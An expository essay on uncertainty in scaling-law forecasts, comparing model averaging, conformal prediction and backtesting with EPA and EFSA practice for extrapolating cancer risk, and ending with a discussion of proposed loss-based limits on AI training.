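Ordinary uncertainty bands treat the chosen equation as certainly right, an important fault that averaging corrects. This is useful when no equation clearly fits the data best. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* compares a single power law for the loss above the floor with a sum of separate laws for its parts, and finds that neither predicts consistently better, so a forecaster with these two fits has good reason to use both. But equations fitted to the same runs share assumptions, such as an unchanged training recipe, and averaging does not remove them. An average of several smooth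 curves fitted to OpenAI's losses from 2022 to 2025 would probably have missed the faster fall in 2026, just as the straight line did.

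## Whether uncertainty bands contain the truth

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. If a researcher makes many forecasts with 95% intervals, about 95% of the results should fall inside them.

Researchers can test coverage by simulation or by backtest. In a simulation, they choose a true curve, generate artificial data from it and count how often the interval contains the known answer. This can supply thousands of cases, but they all depend on the curve the researchers chose. In a backtest, they fit a curve to only the smaller real runs and compare its predictions with larger runs already made. This uses real results, but usually only a few. Even if 20 independent 95% intervals all contain the result, the true coverage could be as low as 86%, because intervals with 86% coverage would still have no misses in 20 about 5% of the time.

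### Benchmark-dose limits in simulations

Toxicologists usually report a 95% lower limit on the benchmark dose. This limit should be at or below the true benchmark dose in 95% of experiments. If it is too high, regulators may allow a riskier dose than they intended.

In *Simulation-based assessment of model selection criteria*, researchers treated a curve fitted to real data as the truth, generated 1,000 artificial data sets with the same doses and group sizes, and fitted nine equations to each. Because they knew the true benchmark dose, they could check every limit against it.

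In *The impact of model uncertainty on benchmark dose estimation*, West, Piegorsch and colleagues (2012) used eight equations and 25 to 1,000 subjects per dose. When they fitted the equation that had generated the data, coverage in large samples was at least 95%. When they fitted a different equation, coverage was often far lower, and in some cases it fell to zero as the samples grew. At worst, the true extra risk at the supposedly safe limit was almost eight times the target.

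More data can make coverage worse because the interval narrows around the wrong value. Suppose the wrong equation puts the benchmark dose 20% too high on average, and the standard error with 50 animals per dose is also 20%. The lower limit, 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, then falls below the true dose 74% of the time. With 200 animals per dose, this drops to 36%, and with 1,000 it drops to 0.2%.

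Choosing the best-fitting equation did not solve the problem, because the right one seldom scored best on the usual measure of fit. Averaging worked better, although averaging the equations' lower limits was unreliable. Wheeler and Bailer instead averaged the curves and found the limit by bootstrapping, which means repeating the fit on many resamples of the data and looking at the spread of the results. Their limits reached the stated coverage in most cases and did better than limits from the best-fitting equation. In 2013 Walter Piegorsch and others from West's team averaged the benchmark doses from all eight equations. The average coverage of their 95% limits was between 97.1% and 99.8%, so the limits were slightly too cautious.

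These results are good evidence for averaging when the risk is around 10%, close to what an experiment can measure, but much weaker evidence when the risk is one in a million. Piegorsch's team also generated its artificial data from the same eight equations that it averaged. The right equation was therefore always in the set, which toxicologists can't be sure of for a real chemical.

### An interval that needed 600,000 training runs

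The last of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods for finding the best model size was to fit the equation L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Besiroglu and colleagues repeated this fit on the 240 runs they had reconstructed:

| Constant | Original | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
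| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| β/(α+β) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.018 |

The last row shows the exponent for the best model size. Hoffmann's other two methods gave about 0.5, so the refit brought the three estimates into agreement.

Hoffmann's team reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times wider. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so narrowing that interval by a factor of 50 would take 2,500 times as many runs as they used, or about 600,000, whereas Hoffmann's team had a little over 400.

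One of Hoffmann's co-authors later explained that their program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the optimiser stopped before it reached the best fit. The team had used bootstrapping to find the interval, and the optimiser stopped early on every resampled data set too. The constants barely moved from their starting values, so the refits all gave nearly the same answer.

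The mistake mattered in practice. The original constants imply training on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The refit gives a ratio of about 20, but its 80% range at 10^26 FLOP runs from 4 to 40. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested the original analysis under various changes and concluded that its guidance was robust, so Hoffmann's advice was much better than the interval reported with it.

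The refit's standard errors also don't account for the choice of which runs to include. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five of the 245 runs. These five had very little training text per parameter, and the equation fitted them badly. Including them raises the estimated floor from 1.82 to 1.89, a change of more than two standard errors.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, warn that even a correct bootstrap understates prediction error. The bootstrap measures how much the fitted curve varies, and that variation shrinks as runs are added, even if the equation is wrong. *M3* (2026), on a model of financial-market data, also notes that its bootstrap intervals assume the equation is right. These intervals exclude chance variation between runs as well, because the researchers trained only one model per configuration.

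An optimiser that finishes properly can still return only one of many good fits. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of runs, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. Extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the fitted curves differed 14- to 146-fold in the compute they implied for the same loss. Poor optimisation caused part of this spread, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best still differed 75-fold. With a few dozen runs, chance alone can easily produce a 1% difference in fit.

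Mlodozeniec and Frei offer an algorithm that finds the range of predictions from all such near-best fits. This range is a useful check on any single forecast, but its coverage is unknown, because the 1% tolerance is a choice and every curve in the range has the same functional form.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of a band from a method's past errors instead of from a theory of how errors arise. *notes on conformal prediction and testing* (2026) describes the simplest version, split conformal prediction, for sorting items into categories. For a scaling law it works like this:

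1. Divide the existing runs at random into a fitting set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the curve to the fitting set.
3. Predict the loss of each of the n calibration runs and record the error as |ln(predicted loss / actual loss)|.
4. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted miss rate. Call it q.
5. For a new run, divide the predicted loss by e^q to get the lower limit and multiply it by e^q to get the upper limit.

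With 19 calibration runs and a 10% miss rate, q is the 18th smallest error. If the new run's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, it has an 18 in 20 chance, or exactly 90%, of being no larger than q. By the same reasoning, a 90% interval needs at least nine calibration runs and a 95% interval needs at least 19.

The argument requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) states the guarantee with this condition. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the equation doesn't even have to be correct, because a bad equation produces large errors and therefore a wide band.

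*Conformalized Scaling Laws*, a 2026 workshop paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, tested the method on artificial data resembling the losses of the Pythia models. It compared the method with ordinary regression bands, like the one calculated earlier for a straight line. At scales beyond the calibration range, the ordinary 95% intervals had a joint coverage of 61.3%, while the conformal 90% intervals had 89.7%. Joint coverage usually means how often the losses at all the held-out scales fall inside their intervals at once. Three independent, correctly calibrated 95% intervals would all contain the true loss only 86% of the time. This could explain part of the ordinary intervals' shortfall, but the conformal intervals were measured the same way and still had much higher coverage, despite their lower stated level.

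Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also say they prove valid coverage for any fitted scaling law without assumptions about the distribution of errors. For larger runs, such a proof still needs exchangeability, which is likely to fail in extrapolation. If errors grow with scale, the next error will probably be among the largest, and a band based on smaller runs will be too narrow.

An uncertainty band calibrated on randomly chosen runs can be too narrow or too wide for the runs that use the most compute. Bryant and Liu fitted the standard two-variable equation to a public set of 400 language-model runs. Its typical error was 0.9% on held-out runs chosen at random but 2.2% on the tenth that used the most compute, so a band calibrated on the random runs would have been less than half as wide as it needed to be. On another data set, in which models often saw the same text many times, the error fell from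 20% to 9%, so the band would have been too wide.

With a more accurate equation, the errors between existing runs can be a worse guide to the errors on larger runs. In backtests by Videau and colleagues, the standard equation's error was about three times as large in the furthest extrapolation as between existing runs. Their own equation was more accurate in both cases, but its error was nearly six times as large in the furthest extrapolation as between runs.

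### A backtest by distance

A conformal band for larger runs should come from errors in predicting larger runs from smaller ones. Bryant and Liu sort the runs by compute, fit the 40% that used the least, and predict the rest. They repeat this, raising the cut by five percentage points at a time until it passes 85%, and collect all the errors. They set the band's upper and lower limits separately, so it can reflect a tendency to predict too high or too low.

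This is a clear improvement on a random split, but it pools errors from short and long extrapolations. The furthest reported test used seven runs with 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the equation. The equation predicted these runs closely and with a narrow band, but they extended the compute range by less than one order of magnitude.

A reader with runs across six orders of magnitude can measure the extrapolation error separately at each distance beyond the fitted range. The reader should fix the equation, the fitting method and the rule for excluding runs before looking at the runs to be held out. The reader can then hold out the top order of magnitude, fit the rest and record the error with its sign. Holding out the top two orders gives errors at distances of one and two orders of magnitude, and holding out the top three gives errors at one, two and three.

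For example, suppose the high-floor curve from earlier is true and there are seven runs, at 1, 10, 100 and so on up to a million times the smallest run's compute. The researcher wrongly sets the floor at 1.6 nats instead of 1.7 and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the remaining loss. Without any noise, the predictions are too low by these amounts, in nats:

| Runs hidden | One order beyond the fit | Two orders beyond | Three orders beyond |
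|---|---|---|---|
| Top one order | 0.022 | | |
| Top two orders | 0.019 | 0.032 | |
| Top three orders | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.040 |
| None (errors on future runs) | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.049 |

In the backtest, the errors grow with distance and all have the same sign, which suggests a wrong floor or a wrong equation. The backtest also gives a fair idea of how large future errors will be, although at every distance the future error is larger than any in the backtest. Even errors at the same distance are not quite exchangeable here, because the wrong floor matters more as the true loss approaches it.

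A record like this can't support a band beyond three orders of magnitude, because it contains no errors from further away. It contains only one error at three orders, but a 90% conformal band needs at least nine. *Predict before you train* has five held-out runs, with a largest error of 0.66%. By the ranking argument, a sixth run of the same kind would have a five in six (83%) chance of an error no larger than that. A run at 10,000 times the fitted compute would not be of the same kind, because the five runs reached only 113 times.

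### Why a hundred tests may count as two

A developer could collect nine errors by repeating the backtest with many small models, but errors from one training recipe are not independent. The runs share a tokenizer, training data, test text and rules for choosing settings, so a fault in any of these affects every run. For instance, the long warm-up in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments distorted all the short runs in the same direction.

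If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then m tests determine the average error only as well as

m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent tests would. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 tests are worth about two. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about nine.

This matters less to a developer predicting a slightly larger model with the same recipe, because most of the shared faults will affect that model too. It matters much more for forecasts of the frontier, where the next model will probably have a new recipe. Evidence about those forecasts has to come from different recipes, each with a forecast from small runs and a large run to compare it with, and few such pairs are public. A hundred backtests of OpenAI's older recipes would have been little help in predicting whether its loss would start falling faster in 2026.

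Intervals based on many model families can work well for a new family. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) used public leaderboards to calculate 95% intervals for benchmark scores, and nearly all of them contained the actual score. For each test, the researchers removed the tested model and its close relatives from the data, but other models of similar size could remain. The result is therefore good evidence that the intervals work for new models similar in scale to existing ones, but much weaker evidence that they work for a model larger than all of those.

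### Forecasts that were wrong in the same direction

Forecasts of AI progress show that people can make the same errors even when they predict separately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts in October. Superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

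Todd scored his own forecasts too. In August 2025 or later, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Of his five forecasts with intervals, three had outcomes inside the interval and two were much too low. That alone is weak evidence of bad calibration, since someone with perfectly calibrated 80% intervals would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. The fact that so many other forecasters were also too low is stronger evidence.

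Asking more people would not have fixed this, because averaging their forecasts removes individual errors but keeps any error they share. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematics problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. For the cybersecurity test Cybench, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. All three forecasts were too low, but the first was off by only 0.7 percentage points.

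Todd attributes much of his error to one question that affected several forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often chose a value halfway between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were all too low. A forecaster could allow for this by moving the whole band upwards, as a conformal band with separate limits would do after a run of low forecasts. But that would help only while the errors stayed in the same direction, and Todd thinks his forecast of AI companies' revenue for the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

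## Separating what was measured from what was assumed

Averaging and better-calibrated bands help most close to the data, but a regulator can't use either to determine which curve holds at a dose 100,000 times lower. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore stopped relying on one fitted curve for the whole dose range. Under EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), analysts fit a curve only as far down as the data support, then extend it to lower doses using a rule they must name and justify.

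### EPA's two steps

The first step is to find the point of departure, the lowest dose at which the data still support an estimate. It is usually a benchmark dose (BMD) for an extra risk of 1% to 10%, because an experiment with about 50 animals per group can support a fitted curve down to that range. Larger studies of people can support estimates below 1%. Analysts normally start from the BMDL, the lower 95% confidence limit on the BMD, so a small or noisy experiment gives a lower, more cautious starting dose. EPA also asks them to report the central estimate and the upper limit.

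If the point of departure is above some of the tested doses, the extrapolation wastes the data from those doses about the curve's shape. A point of departure far below the tested doses already depends on the choice of equation, although the usual equations tend to give similar doses down to a risk of about 1%.

The second step is the extrapolation. In the linear version, the analyst draws a straight line from the point of departure to zero extra risk at zero dose. Suppose the BMDL for 10% extra risk is 2 mg/kg per day. Then

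slope = 0.10 / 2 = 0.05 per mg/kg per day

dose for a one-in-a-million risk = 0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 mg/kg per day

That dose is 100,000 times below the point of departure. This factor is 10% divided by one in a million, which is the same for any chemical, so the experiment determines only the point of departure.

The procedure removes most of the disagreement over dieldrin. The one-hit, Weibull and probit equations give benchmark doses of 0.54, 1.1 and 1.3 ppm. When the equations themselves are extrapolated to a one-in-a-million risk, their doses differ by a factor of about 20,000. Straight lines from the three benchmark doses give 0.000005, 0.000011 and 0.000013 ppm. This agreement comes entirely from the straight-line rule and provides no new evidence about dieldrin at low doses.

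EPA's analysts use the straight line in three situations:

- The chemical damages DNA directly and causes mutations.
- People's existing exposures are already close to doses that contribute to cancer, which is Crump and colleagues' additivity argument.
- Nobody has established how the chemical causes cancer.

The nonlinear version requires enough evidence to establish the mode of action (the sequence of events from the chemical's first contact with a cell to a tumour) and to conclude that the response is not linear at low doses. "Nonlinear" here means that the curve has a slope of zero at zero dose, though it need not have a threshold. By default, the analyst divides the point of departure by uncertainty factors to get a reference dose. With the traditional factors of 10 for differences between animals and people and 10 for differences among people, the reference dose in the example is 0.02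 mg/kg per day, a thousand times the linear result.

The decision about mechanism can matter far more than the fitted curve, and a reader can see who made it and on what evidence. If both extrapolation rules have good biological support, the analyst can report both. An analyst needs both for some chemicals, because they kill cells at high doses and cause mutations at lower ones.

A single starting dose leaves out a lot, so EPA asks for a short description of the animals, the type of effect and the slope of the curve to go with it. The large ED01 mouse experiment shows why the slope matters. Its curves for bladder and liver cancer cross between a 10% and a 1% response, so which cancer is more common depends on whether the dose is above or below the crossing.

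### A ratio instead of a risk

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) takes the first step and largely declines the second. For substances that damage DNA and cause cancer, its assessors calculate a margin of exposure, which EFSA's *Margin of Exposure* defines as

margin of exposure = reference point / estimated human intake

EFSA calls the point of departure the reference point. If the BMDL is 2 mg/kg per day and people take in 0.0001 mg/kg per day, the margin of exposure is 20,000.

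EFSA considers a margin of 10,000 or more to be of low concern when the reference point comes from an animal study. That figure is the product of four factors of 10. Two are the traditional factors for differences between species and among people. The third allows for differences in how well human cells repair DNA, and the fourth for remaining uncertainties. For other substances that lack a safe intake level, the minimum is usually 100, but data can change it. EFSA's experts accepted a margin of 80 for sulfites, a group of food preservatives, because they had measurements of how people's responses differ.

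The margin helps officials set priorities. Suppose a second contaminant has a BMDL of 0.01 mg/kg per day and an intake of 0.00001. People consume ten times less of it than of the first, but its margin is only 1,000, so it deserves attention sooner. Before 2005, the general advice was to keep all such contaminants as low as reasonably achievable, which gave officials no way to rank them by potency. In *risk characterisation methods*, the UK's advisory committee on carcinogens kept that general duty but also recommended using the margin to set priorities and explain risks to the public.

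If we assume that extra risk is proportional to dose, we can convert a margin of exposure into a risk. When the reference point is the dose that causes 10% extra risk, the risk is 0.1 divided by the margin, so a margin of 20,000 gives a risk of five in a million. EFSA does not make this conversion. Its *Assessing the safety of genotoxic and carcinogenic impurities* says that the margin indicates the level of concern but "does not quantify the risk as such". EFSA began revising its 2005 guidance in 2024 and expects to finish by the end of 2027.

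### Three criticisms

A common complaint is that people come to treat defaults as facts. An official who finds a slope of 0.05 in a database may take it for a measured property of the chemical, and a company that funds research on mechanism may find that no amount of evidence will change the rule. EPA tried to address this in its 2005 guidelines, which tell analysts to begin with all the evidence and use a default only to fill a gap. The guidelines also openly describe defaults as partly "matters of policy", but they contain no step-by-step test for when a gap exists. According to EPA's *Summary Response to Public Comments*, some commenters on the drafts had asked for specific examples of how analysts would choose a point of departure and judge mechanisms with little data.

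The US National Research Council's 2009 report *Science and Decisions* recommended keeping defaults, but with written criteria for departing from them, and proposed that the alternative should be clearly superior to the default. It also identified assumptions so familiar that nobody had listed them, such as treating a chemical with no data as if it carried no risk. Keeping defaults with criteria for departure is better than abolishing them, because an analyst without a default still has to assume something.

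Another criticism is that the rule hides uncertainty. The BMDL allows for chance in the experiment, but no confidence limit covers the assumption that risk follows a straight line below it. In Bailey and colleagues' trout experiment, the linear method was far more cautious than the curves that fitted the tumours, but a reader given only the slope would not know this. EPA acknowledges that its estimates are more likely to overstate risk than to understate it. *Science and Decisions* recommended also reporting the risk under an alternative assumption when it is about as plausible as the default. This would help only where someone has developed a credible alternative.

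Critics of the margin of exposure make the opposite complaint, that it gives no risk estimate. A government can't use this ratio to work out how many cancers a filter would prevent. EPA's reference dose has the same limitation, and EPA says that economists need to know how the probability of cancer changes above and below that dose. *Science and Decisions* proposed tying reference doses to a stated risk, such as one in 100,000.

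EFSA's approach is reasonable, since a risk estimate at doses far below the data would mostly restate the assumed line. But the margin also depends on assumptions. Many foods would be rated "low concern" if the margin had to cover three factors of 10, but "concern" if it had to cover four, and the fourth is for uncertainties that nobody has measured. The margin is enough to decide which contaminant to investigate first, but comparing costs and benefits requires a risk estimate and therefore an assumed curve.

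### A format for scaling forecasts

A scaling forecast could also keep its measured and assumed parts separate. The following format is a proposal inferred from the regulators' experience and from the record of scaling forecasts. It is not an existing standard. A forecaster would state:

1. The largest run in the fit and its training recipe.
2. The extrapolation factor for each prediction.
3. The greatest distance at which backtests succeeded, with the number of tests and their errors.
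4. An uncertainty band, based on those errors, for predictions within that distance.
5. Beyond that distance, the spread across equations that fit the data about equally well, with no percentage attached.
6. Named scenarios in which the recipe changes.

The tested distance in the third item has the same purpose as the point of departure. Beyond it, a forecaster can no longer use past errors to support a forecast. Unlike a toxicologist, the forecaster can extend this distance by training a larger model.

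Hoffmann and colleagues' study of how to split compute between parameters and text is a useful trial, because its constants are public. The largest of its nine compute budgets was 3×10^21 FLOP. The recipe was one type of language model trained on DeepMind's own collection of text. Let m be compute as a multiple of that largest budget. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants and the best split at every budget, the predicted loss is

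L = 1.82 + 0.400·m^(−0.178)

Many other equations would fit about as well. For example,

L = 2.22·(1 + log₁₀(m)/4.9)^(−0.389)

stays within 0.006 nats of the first equation at all nine budgets, but has no floor. No theory supports it. It can't hold forever, since the loss would eventually approach zero, but it doesn't fall to even 1 nat until m is about 10^33. Chance differences between runs are larger than 0.006 nats, so it would take many repeated runs to tell the two equations apart within the data.

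The completed format looks like this, with losses in nats:

| | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 3×10^22 | 3×10^24 | 3×10^27 |
| Band from backtests | 2.07 to 2.10 (borrowed) | none | none |
| Power law with a floor | 2.09 | 1.94 | 1.85 |
| Equation without a floor | 2.07 | 1.84 | 1.63 |
| Scenario: recipe worth 44 times the compute | 1.96 | 1.88 | 1.84 |
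| Scenario: exponent halves after the largest run | 2.15 | 2.04 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla, the study's best-known test, was trained at 192 times the largest budget. It was good evidence for the advice on model size, but its task scores don't measure the error in a loss forecast. The band therefore uses the 0.7% error that Gadre and colleagues found for two models at about 280 and 370 times their largest fitting run. Two tests of a different recipe are weak evidence, and far too few for a 90% band. Comparing Chinchilla's predicted and measured loss on the same text would be much better. Even one run would be informative, because the two equations differ by 0.06 nats at that scale.

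At ten times the largest budget, the two equations predict nearly the same loss. At 1,000 times, their predictions differ by 0.09 nats. At a million times, the equation with a floor implies that nearly all the possible progress has already been made, while the other predicts that loss will fall 0.59 nats below its value at the largest budget. A standard uncertainty band around either curve would not show this disagreement.

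The scenarios are rougher. The 44-fold gain is the product of Patel and Han's gains from better data and better model design. The table applies it to the power law with a floor, although Patel and Han measured task scores in models far smaller than these. The scenario with a halved exponent could describe a shortage of text. The corrected constants imply about 86 trillion tokens for a run of 3×10^27 FLOP. A developer without that much good text would have to repeat some of it or generate more, and either would change the training recipe.

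A forecaster could abuse the fifth item by adding ever stranger equations until the range is too wide to be informative. EPA faced the same problem and recommended one standard curve-fitting procedure, partly because many alternatives without context don't help anyone decide. A forecaster could fix the list of equations before seeing the predictions, keep only those that fit the data to within the noise, and name one as the default. The power law with a floor is the obvious default because it has the best record. Readers who need one number can then use the default's prediction, knowing that the choice of equation is a convention.

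### Limits based on loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI developers use loss to decide when to pause. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the key passage. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki also expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be.

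overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the losses behind this expectation. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The proposed window is therefore only 0.06 to 0.08 nats below a loss that OpenAI has already reached.

Much of the reporting format would be blank for this forecast, because outsiders can't calculate an extrapolation factor without compute figures for OpenAI's models. The increase in compute required also depends heavily on the assumed floor. With a scaling exponent of 0.18, going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes 2.5 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.3, about six times if it is 0.5 and about 280 times if it is 0.65. If the floor is 0.70, no amount of compute is enough to reach 0.69.

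The projected dates span an equally wide range. The line that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted to 2026 reaches about 0.77 in December. At the rate of 0.156 nats a year since February, a publicly released model would enter the window around May 2027 and leave it by July. At the earlier rate of 0.022, it would enter in early 2030 and leave in early 2031. OpenAI's unreleased model is already ahead of the line, so the company could reach the window sooner.

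The step from loss to capability has even less support. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Without such predictions, there is nothing to backtest and so no basis for a band. Pachocki's warning is reasonable as a guess from recent experience, but 0.68 isn't a measured boundary between safe and dangerous models.

But a limit may not need that boundary. Developers could set the limit slightly below the lowest loss at which they have thoroughly tested a model, then move it after testing the next one. This would use loss much as EFSA uses the margin of exposure, to decide when something deserves attention without estimating how harmful it is. The steps would have to be small, because a model could gain several new capabilities in one large step. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls perplexity a natural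 metric for many kinds of limits.

To compare their models' losses, companies would first have to measure the same thing. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 91 nats. If one tokenizer splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, the losses per token are 0.70 and 0.51. The second model would be far past a limit of 0.70 that the first had only just reached. Dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens removes the tokenizer's effect. Ivanov compared open models with a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Companies would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on. Mowshowitz thinks comparisons between companies can wait, because the most useful information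 at first is how loss changes within one company's models.

A limit based on loss would be incomplete even if loss were measured perfectly, because loss excludes reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but very different abilities. Kaplan replied to OpenAI on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), one problem Anthropic raised is the incentive to rely more on reinforcement learning. Another is that developers could spend a pause finding better ways to train, which could make the end of the pause dangerous. If a developer tripled its training efficiency while it waited, its next model could go well past the old limit in a single run.

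Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for a second limit based on capability tests. Such a limit would catch a model like o3 if the tests were hard enough and covered the dangerous abilities. It would also need its own record of forecasts and errors, because a good forecast of loss is little help in predicting how soon a model will pass a particular test.

EPA's experience is most relevant to the milestone. An analyst may depart from the linear default only after establishing a chemical's mode of action, and the National Research Council warned in 1994 that case-by-case exceptions would damage the credibility of the process. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring" is similarly open to interpretation, and a company that has reached the limit would have a strong financial reason to decide that its newest tool qualifies. Developers could reduce that temptation by agreeing beforehand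 on what the tool must detect, how often it may fail and who outside the company will test it.
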